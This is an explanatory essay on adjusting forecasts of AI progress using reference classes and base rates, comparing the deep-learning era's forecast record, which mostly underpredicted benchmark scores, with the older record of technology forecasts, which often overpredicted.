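# Correcting AI Forecasts: The Deep-Learning Record and the General Record of Technology Forecasting

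## What is a reference class, and how does a track record correct a forecast?

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually give the year by which an AI system will pass a given test or do a given kind of work. Researchers gather these forecasts from surveys, expert panels and forecasting tournaments. Many turn out wrong, and if the errors tend to go in one direction, a forecaster can try to correct for them by adding years to a new forecast when earlier ones were too early, or subtracting years when they were too late. The correction depends on which earlier forecasts the forecaster consults, and for AI, two plausible choices lead to opposite corrections.

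The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a typical date to correct. The panel's members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. In April and May 2026 they estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030. The date was 2028 for the median superforecaster (someone picked for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 2037 for the median member of the public.

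A reader could argue for moving the experts' forecast of 2030 earlier or later. The same survey asked how long a task AI models would manage at 80% success by the end of 2026, starting from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR, the research organisation that takes these measurements, published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. One case is thin evidence, but forecasts of AI test scores since about 2012 have mostly been too slow, which favours a date before 2030. An argument for a later date is that forecasts about technology in general have a reputation for expecting progress too soon.

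Deep learning became the main method in AI around 2012. It trains large networks of simple computing units on data, so that the networks pick up patterns nobody programmed. Researchers track its progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

### The inside view and the outside view

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

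He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams that had started from scratch had fared from the same stage onward. Fox realised, with some embarrassment, that about 40% of them had never finished. Of the rest, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the present team a little below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the book.

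Fox's teams formed a reference class, which is the set of past cases a forecaster compares with a new case to estimate its outcome. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class, and here the base rate of failure was about 40%. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky named two ways of forecasting, the inside view and the outside view. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the particulars of the case, such as the chapters already written and those still to write. One who takes the outside view starts from what happened in the reference class. Fox knew everything he needed to take the outside view, but his private estimate was still as hopeful as everyone else's.

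Kahneman calls the match between "seven to ten years" and the actual eight a fluke, and Fox's recollections were not a proper survey. Kahneman bases his case for the outside view on more general grounds, including arithmetic. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) point out that a building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be large. With ten independent mishaps at 10% each, it is 65%. People planning from the inside tend to miss this and so underestimate time and cost, a habit Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy. Adding a margin for slippage rarely corrects the error, because the adjusted figure stays too close to the first one.

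### From past errors to an uplift

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the outside view into a procedure for public works called reference class forecasting. The forecaster first picks a class of similar finished projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, and then plots how far those projects overran their budgets. Finally, the forecaster places the new project in that distribution and raises its estimate accordingly, by an amount called the uplift.

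The reference class for British roads contained 172 finished projects. Of these, 40% overran by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%. A planner who will accept a 20% risk of going over budget therefore adds 32%, so a motorway estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million. A planner who will accept a 50% risk adds 15%. Rail projects overran more, so planners add 57% for a 20% risk and 40% for a 50% risk.

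Planners first used these figures in October 2004, on a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The line's promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup, reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts to the same base cost. It estimated that a budget of £357 million would have a 50% chance of being enough, and a budget of £400 million an 80% chance. The calculation used no other information about the Edinburgh project. Arup thought both estimates were probably low, since the uplifts suit projects at the point of decision and the tram line was at an earlier stage.

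A planner may adjust the uplift when there is evidence that the new project is safer or riskier than its class. The procedure in the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) requires objective evidence for such adjustments, because the planner's optimism can otherwise bias the forecast again.

This correction works only because construction forecasts tend to err in one direction. Flyvbjerg reports average cost overruns of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over the 70 years for which he had data. He reasons that poor data or weak models would have produced errors scattered around zero, and that those errors would have shrunk as methods improved. He instead blames optimism and promoters who deliberately understate costs to win funding. Where early and late errors balance, a track record gives no reason to shift a new forecast, though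 it may give a reason to widen the range around it.

Kahneman and Tversky regarded some forecasts as essentially unique. To forecast the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, for example, they thought an expert had to rely on the particulars alone. But they also suggested getting around this difficulty by forecasting a different quantity. The development costs of two unlike products are hard to compare, but the percentages by which each ran over budget are easier, because overruns reflect how realistic planners are, and planners in different fields have a good deal in common. The same approach makes it possible to correct AI forecasts from a track record. Nobody has a collection of past cases in which AI reached a given milestone, but there are many past forecasts whose errors can be measured. Changing the quantity does not show whether the people who made those errors resemble the people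 forecasting now.

Nor does the outside view require throwing the inside view away. Kahneman and Tversky proposed moving an expert's estimate toward the class average by an amount that depends on how well such experts predict:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000, and he can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert that 80% into a rough *r* of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1). The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. A publisher with no predictive skill (*r* = 0) should forecast 4,000 for every book, and he should keep his 12,000 only if his skill is perfect (*r* = 1).

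Kahneman and Tversky accept the objection that this rule will almost never predict something exceptional. They reply that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones exceptional. This is a good reply for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, but a weaker one for somebody with a single forecast that matters a great deal. Flyvbjerg also concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that the right class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies.

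### Measuring the error in a date

Cost overruns are measured as a percentage of the budget. Errors in forecast dates can be measured in two ways. The signed error is the actual date minus the forecast date, so it is negative when the event came early. The time ratio is the actual wait divided by the forecast wait. If a forecaster says in 2020 that a milestone will arrive in 2030, and it arrives in 2025, the signed error is minus five years and the time ratio is 0.5.

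| Outcome | Signed error | Time ratio | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The milestone arrives in 2024 | −6 years | 0.4 | Underprediction |
| The milestone arrives in 2035 | +5 years | 1.5 | Overprediction |
| The milestone has still not arrived in 2034 | more than +4 years | more than 1.4 | Overprediction |

Underprediction means progress came sooner or went further than forecast. Overprediction means it came later or fell short, or that the forecast event has not happened. The terms also cover forecasts of a level at a fixed date. For example, a forecaster who expects a benchmark score of 60% by December has underpredicted if the score is 80%.

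A miss can look large by one measure and small by the other. Kahneman's team forecast two years and took eight, for a signed error of +6 years and a time ratio of 4. If an event forecast for thirty years out arrives six years late, the signed error is the same but the time ratio is only 1.2. The difference comes from the horizon, the time between when a forecast is made and the date it is about, so anyone who averages errors over short and long horizons has to decide which measure to use.

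From here on, *underprediction* and *overprediction* always refer to progress, never to waiting time. The forecaster who said ten years for something that took four overestimated the time and so underpredicted progress. Kahneman's team did the reverse. "Optimistic" and "pessimistic" are ambiguous too, partly because their meaning depends on whether the speaker wants the event to happen.

### One forecast, many classes

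Choosing the class is the hard part. Kahneman and Tversky illustrated this with a publisher who could compare a new book with others by the same author, others on the same topic, or hardcover novels. The widest class gives the most stable statistics, but it groups books that have little in common. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but there may be few of them, and the new book could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise in this example, but they gave no formula for finding one in other cases.

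Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. These statistics can both be true, so a doctor treating an Englishman with tuberculosis would have two sound base rates that support opposite recommendations.

Hans Reichenbach gave the best-known rule for such cases in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The rule is sensible and settles many cases in which one class sits inside another. But it doesn't specify how many cases make a statistic reliable, and it doesn't settle the case of Venn's doctor, where the two classes overlap but neither contains the other. The figures for each class don't determine the figure for people who belong to both, so Reichenbach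 advised collecting more cases from the overlap.

*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that other theories of probability either share the problem with frequentism, which defines probability as how often something happens in a class, or avoid it by saying too little to guide anyone. If probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, someone must still say which features of the set-up count. If it is the support that evidence gives to a claim, it changes with the evidence included. If it is a person's degree of belief, a theory that requires only that beliefs be consistent with one another gives no advice about what to believe, and a theory that tells people to match their beliefs to observed frequencies must specify the class in which those frequencies are measured.

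Hájek thinks half of the problem disappears if every probability is a probability *given* some condition. The patient's chance given that he is English and his chance given that he is consumptive are then different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. The practical half remains, because the doctor still has to act on one of them. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) discusses Hájek's argument and concludes that the difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should constrain a person's degrees of belief.

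Like the patient, the experts' forecast of 2030 belongs to several classes. These include AI forecasts made since 2012 and the much larger class of technology forecasts made since the 1950s. They also include forecasts by expert panels, forecasts about software, and forecasts with a horizon of about four years. The AI class is contained in the technology class, so Reichenbach's rule selects the AI record over the technology record if the AI statistics are reliable. The other three classes only partly overlap with these two, so the rule doesn't determine whether to use them instead.

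## How did forecasts made in the deep-learning era turn out?

Reichenbach's rule requires reliable statistics, and AI has perhaps a few hundred scored forecasts, nearly all from 2016 or later and many about benchmark scores. This deep-learning record, meaning the forecasts of AI progress since about 2012 and their outcomes, has a reputation for underprediction. The benchmark forecasts of 2021 and 2022 did underestimate progress. But people who follow AI closely have made much more accurate forecasts since the end of 2024, and forecasts about cars and robots have mostly overestimated progress.

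### Benchmark scores from 2021 to 2025

In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted scores for June 2022 on two benchmarks designed to be hard. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. Random guessing scores about 25%, and the best model scored 44% when the benchmark came out in September 2020. MATH has problems from contests for top US high-school students. In January 2021 the best model solved about 7% of them, and the benchmark's creators thought larger models alone would not bring much progress.

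The superforecasters expected 57% on MMLU, and the best model scored 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. The researcher Ajeya Cotra recounts in her blog Planned Obsolescence that Steinhardt himself had expected a lower MATH score than the superforecasters did, and that he believed most of his colleagues expected even slower progress.

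In mid-2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so progress was slightly slower than his median forecast on MATH and slightly faster on MMLU. These are only two results, but they show a difficulty with correcting forecasts. Steinhardt had already learnt from the 2021 miss, and raising his new MATH forecast to allow for that miss would have made it less accurate.

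Other forecasters kept underpredicting. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

Four of the answers concerned what AI systems could do. Models had scored much higher than participants expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7% (9.3% for MATH, 7.2%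 for MMLU, 20.1% for QuALITY and 2.3% for the Olympiad). Domain experts had given them an average of 24.6% (21.4% for MATH, 25% for MMLU, 43.5% for QuALITY and 8.6% for the Olympiad).

The median superforecaster expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median domain expert expected it in 2030. These forecasts were about 10 and 5 years too late (signed errors of −10 and −5 years). Counting from 2022, gold took roughly 0.2 and 0.4 times as long as forecast (the time ratios).

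Giving 25% to something that happens isn't in itself a mistake, since one in four such things should happen, but here all four did. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the domain experts'. But much the same advances in language models led to all four, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

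Cotra thought in 2023 that the participants had also badly underestimated how much companies would spend. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million, but she expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025. Underestimating spending would help explain why their forecasts of scores were too low.

### The same tournament on climate technology

The superforecasters made the opposite error about climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the domain experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide direct air capture plants would extract from the atmosphere that year was 0.32 million tonnes, and the domain experts' was 0.60 million. The plants captured 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were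 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

In these comparisons the domain experts expected more than the superforecasters did, which put them nearer the truth on AI and further from it on climate. The superforecasters expected too little on AI and too much on climate during the same few months, so they can't have had a general habit of caution or enthusiasm. Because their error varied with the subject, a reference class of "forecasts by superforecasters" would give no clear direction for a correction.

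Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians still did not beat trend extrapolation.

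The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur, or quantities that change slowly. Their success doesn't mean that extending the earlier trend would have predicted the jump on MATH, where scores had been rising slowly.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The next large group of questions is due to resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts put it at 9%.

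### Benchmarks against other indicators

Forecasters have underpredicted only some measures of AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined questions that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

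For each question, Prieto calculated the percentile of the forecast at which the outcome fell, from 0 for the slowest progress to 100 for the fastest. Outcomes should spread evenly across this range if forecasts are unbiased and crowd toward 100 if forecasters underpredict progress. Prieto pooled all the questions and found no significant departure from an even spread.

Forecasters underpredicted benchmark scores but overpredicted computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overpredicted the economic indicators, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. When they overpredicted, they often missed badly. The outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of their forecast than between the 10th and the 50th.

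Prieto doubts that the evidence is good enough to conclude that AI does well on tests while the world responds slowly. The computing questions included the combined power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

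The forecasts weren't especially good either. About 70% beat a forecast that treated every value in the range as equally likely, but their average score was well below that of forecasts on other Metaculus questions about quantities. Forecasts made about two years ahead did no worse than those made less than a year ahead. Prieto found no sign of bias in an earlier Metaculus series with 34 resolved questions about AI.

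A reader who used all of these questions as the reference class would not adjust a new forecast, while one who used only the benchmark questions would adjust it toward faster progress. Both classes come from the same website, the same tournament and mostly the same years, so a reader who decides to use "AI forecasts" as the reference class still has to choose which ones.

### Surveys of AI researchers

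Benchmark scores are easy to check, but people often care more about achievements that have to be described in words. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about 32 such achievements, including folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. The 352 respondents estimated the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of succeeding. Grace repeated the questions in 2022 with about 740 respondents, most of them new.

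*Through a Glass Darkly*, by the writer Scott Alexander, graded both surveys in 2023. He found no overall bias in the 2016 forecasts: six milestones came early and six came late or were overdue. The median forecast for the history essay was 2023, which he graded as exactly right. Only one milestone fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence range. They had been confident that AI would by then beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, and it had not.

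The direction of the errors varied with the type of task. Most of the milestones reached early involved language or programming. AI systems wrote simple Python code in 2021 and transcribed varied accents in 2022, though the median forecast for both was 2026. The overdue milestones included StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry (median forecast mid-2021), and beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of training. Planned Obsolescence likewise describes language as ahead of the forecasts and games and robotics as behind them.

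When Alexander graded the 2022 survey in 2023, he counted nine milestones that came early and none that came late. None could have been late yet, because the earliest median date in the survey was 2024, for Angry Birds, so the count is weaker evidence of underprediction than it looks. Some of the nine had also happened before the survey. A program had beaten professional poker players in 2019, yet the researchers' median date for that milestone was 2027.

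ChatGPT is a better test. OpenAI released it about three months after the survey, and the judges ruled that it met five previously unmet milestones.

The researchers' median forecasts for these five milestones had been four, five, five, nine and ten years. These were the milestones reached soonest, so they exaggerate the typical error, but forecasts of four to ten years for something three months away are still very poor.

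Alexander suspects that many respondents had no detailed model and named a number of years that sounded reasonable. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. The wording of the question also affected the answers. In 2016 the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when Grace asked about automating every occupation. If researchers keep naming similar numbers of years, their forecasts will look well calibrated when progress happens to match and far too late when it speeds up, so their past errors would be a poor guide to future ones.

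### Forecasts made since the end of 2024

In a survey around the end of 2024, the AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people about the state of AI a year later. They weren't typical experts, since most had five years' experience in AI or less and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, analysed their forecasts for five benchmarks.

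| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
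| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

Two of the median forecasts were almost exactly right. The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on OSWorld, and their Cybench forecast was off by 20 points. Some had assumed that companies would be reluctant to report high cybersecurity scores. Their 80% ranges were about the right width, since about 80% of such ranges should contain the outcome.

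The FrontierMath median combines forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored about 24% on the benchmark in the company's own tests. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made after it were about 10% too high.

People who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. Some of the best-known believers in fast progress did badly because they expected too much. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two of the project's members were the least accurate on RE-Bench and another was the least accurate on SWE-bench Verified.

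The forecasters did less well outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even from the correct $6.4 billion, the two- or threefold growth that many assumed would have reached at most $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. The revenue result shows that real-world effects don't always lag behind forecasts, even when the forecasters are unusually bullish.

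The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has been slower to catch up. In November and December 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, nearly five years earlier than the median expert expected.

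That forecast was clearly too low, though the small test makes the miss look larger. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but different ones, for a total of three.

The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 have come closer. With more than seven months of the year remaining, METR's May measurement was already near the experts' median. It had passed the public's forecast of 3 hours but not the superforecasters' 3.5 hours.

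Cotra, who had warned others about underprediction, thinks she underpredicted AI capabilities again. In January 2026 she forecast the length, in human working time, of the longest task that METR would report a model completing half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours. Within weeks she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026). She later thought AI had also disproved her forecast that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but she found the case more ambiguous when she re-examined it for Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026).

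In November 2026 METR published a study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, after spending August to October examining the company's internal data. METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research, but called that figure very uncertain. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

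Few people had forecast an effect this large. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Greenblatt's forecast was too low if METR's central estimate is right, but his upper figure would be about right if the true figure is at the bottom of METR's range.

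Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new METR measurements that included longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving exponentially at some tasks whose results a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They did worse at tasks that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most forecasts in the deep-learning record concern tasks whose results a computer can check, so forecasts about other tasks may not have the same errors.

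### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Driverless cars are the best-known overprediction of the period. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reviews 20 forecasts that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true, even late. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, but remote staff sometimes direct them, so Brooks does not count them as fully driverless. A more lenient judge would say some of the forecasts came true late. Brooks predicted in 2018 that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would not arrive before 2032, and he concedes that Waymo's service in San Francisco already looks like one.

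In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Progress in robotics has also been slow. Brooks (2026) wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that, as of mid-2026, nobody had yet demonstrated a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home or reliably help an elderly person in and out of bed.

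The April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded its first year and put measurable progress at about 65% of the forecast pace. At that rate, a year of forecast progress takes about 18 months. People now disagree about whether progress is still behind the scenario. Zvi reads METR's study of Anthropic as showing that events are several months ahead of it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the scenario implies, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026.

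### The forecasts and their outcomes

| Source | Forecast date | Target | Forecast | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 2016 | 32 milestones, AI Impacts survey | Median years | Six early, six late | No overall bias |
| Hinton | 2016 | AI replacing radiologists | Five to ten years | Hospitals still train them | Overprediction |
| Brooks | By 2017 | Driverless cars, 18 forecasts now due | By 2025 or earlier | None met, by a strict count | Overprediction |
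| Prieto | Before mid-2023 | Benchmark scores | Metaculus forecasts | Higher than forecast | Underprediction |
| Prieto | Before mid-2023 | Computing power and papers | Metaculus forecasts | Lower than forecast | Overprediction |
| Planned Obsolescence | 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57% | 68% | Underprediction |
| Planned Obsolescence | 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 13% | 50% | Underprediction |
| Planned Obsolescence | 2022 | MATH and MMLU, July 2023 | Steinhardt's medians | 41st and 66th percentiles | Close |
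| Alexander | 2022 | Five milestones ChatGPT met | 4 to 10 years | About three months | Underprediction |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | Olympiad gold | 2035 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts) | 2025 | Underprediction |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | 7–20% (superforecasters) and 21–44% (experts) for the scores reached | Scores reached | Underprediction |
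| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | Green hydrogen cost, 2024 | $4.50 (superforecasters), $3.50 (experts) per kg | $7.50 per kg | Overprediction |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | Direct air capture, 2024 | 0.32 (superforecasters), 0.60 (experts) million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes | Overprediction |
| Epoch AI | End of 2024 | RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 2025 | 1.1 and 40% | 1.13 and 40.7% | Close |
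| Epoch AI | End of 2024 | SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Overprediction |
| Epoch AI | End of 2024 | Cybench and OSWorld, 2025 | 62% and 60% | 82% and 72.6% | Underprediction |
| Epoch AI | End of 2024 | Revenue of three AI companies, 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Underprediction |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | Pace of progress in *AI 2027* | 100% | About 65% in the first year | Overprediction |
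| Forecasting Research Institute | Late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Underprediction |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | April–May 2026 | METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May | Not yet settled |

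## How did older and broader technology forecasts turn out?

The 2022 forecasts for green hydrogen and direct air capture belong to the general record of technology forecasting, which covers technologies of all kinds, mostly from the 1950s on. Few researchers have used a large set of forecasts to test whether this record deserves its reputation for overprediction. The main studies report success rates from 14% to 76%, but a success rate alone doesn't show whether the failed forecasts gave dates that were too early or too late.

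### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

The most famous list of old technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book. Kahn had been a nuclear strategist at RAND before co-founding the Hudson Institute, and the book made him the leading figure in futurology. The list contains 100 technical innovations that he and Wiener called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

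For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts from industry and universities independently rate the list's 100 forecasts from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 something that had not happened yet but might, a 4 a plain error and a 5 an absurdity. A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 did. This rule is fairly strict, since a forecast that six judges rated 2 and two judges rated 3 would average 2.25 and fail.

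The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to forecasts of human hibernation (for hours or for months), nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap ground-based defences against ballistic missiles. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication passed. In the other eight fields, which included defence, aerospace, materials and health, half or fewer passed.

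A list of things that will exist by 2000 can be wrong only by including things that don't arrive. How badly Kahn and Wiener overpredicted depends on how sure they were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation arriving before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers the plainest reading, that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive. That would be extreme overconfidence. When untrained people say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question, they are right 70 to 80% of the time.

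Muehlhauser had doubts about this reading because many of the forecasts were so radical and specific that he found it hard to imagine anyone expecting nearly all of them to come true. Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that 90 to 95 of the innovations each had a great likelihood of arriving, which could be a probability as low as 65%. They should then have expected about 60 successes, and 45 would be a much smaller miss.

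He concluded from a second list in the book that the plain reading was probably right after all. It has 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener put at even odds, give or take a factor of five. That range runs from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on the first list was likelier than everything on the second, each of the 100 innovations on the first list had a probability above 83%. This inference depends heavily on a loose remark about betting odds, and Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

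The dispute affects how much to correct a new forecast. If the forecasters gave each of the 100 innovations a 50% chance, they were nearly right, and their 45 successes are no reason to move new forecasts later. The same record would justify a large correction if they were 90% sure of each innovation.

### Early and late arrivals

Two connected studies compared forecast dates with actual ones. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used technology forecasts that a consultancy had gathered for the US Department of Defense. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covered forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins also worked on the earlier study, and she reports there were 300 forecasts in that project.

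Both studies counted a forecast as a success if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast horizon before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. This corresponds to a time ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. Unlike Albright's judges, these researchers counted a forecast as a failure if the event happened too early.

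Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that about 38 to 39% of the first study's forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at longer ones. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts with horizons beyond 20 years as outliers, and found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait for an event as to underestimate it.

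They also found that expert panels made the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, so experts seemed best at predicting whether something would occur. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when it would occur.

For the second study, Mullins and her colleagues took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The documents included Kahn and Wiener's book, NASA reports, United Nations projections and *Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resources. The researchers judged 761 of the forecasts precise enough to check and determined the outcomes of 435.

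About a third of the 435 forecasts in Mullins's study succeeded. Technology forecasts did slightly better than average, with 47 successes out of 128 (37%). Population forecasts did best, at 41%, and economic forecasts did worst, with 17 successes out of 91 (19%). Forecasts more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36% of the time and forecasts 10 years ahead 34%, so the success rate didn't fall sharply at longer horizons as it did in the earlier study. Forecasts with longer horizons were allowed a larger timing error, which helps them, but the earlier study had the same rule. The studies' results may differ because the forecasts came from different documents or covered different subjects, since most of the 435 weren't about technology.

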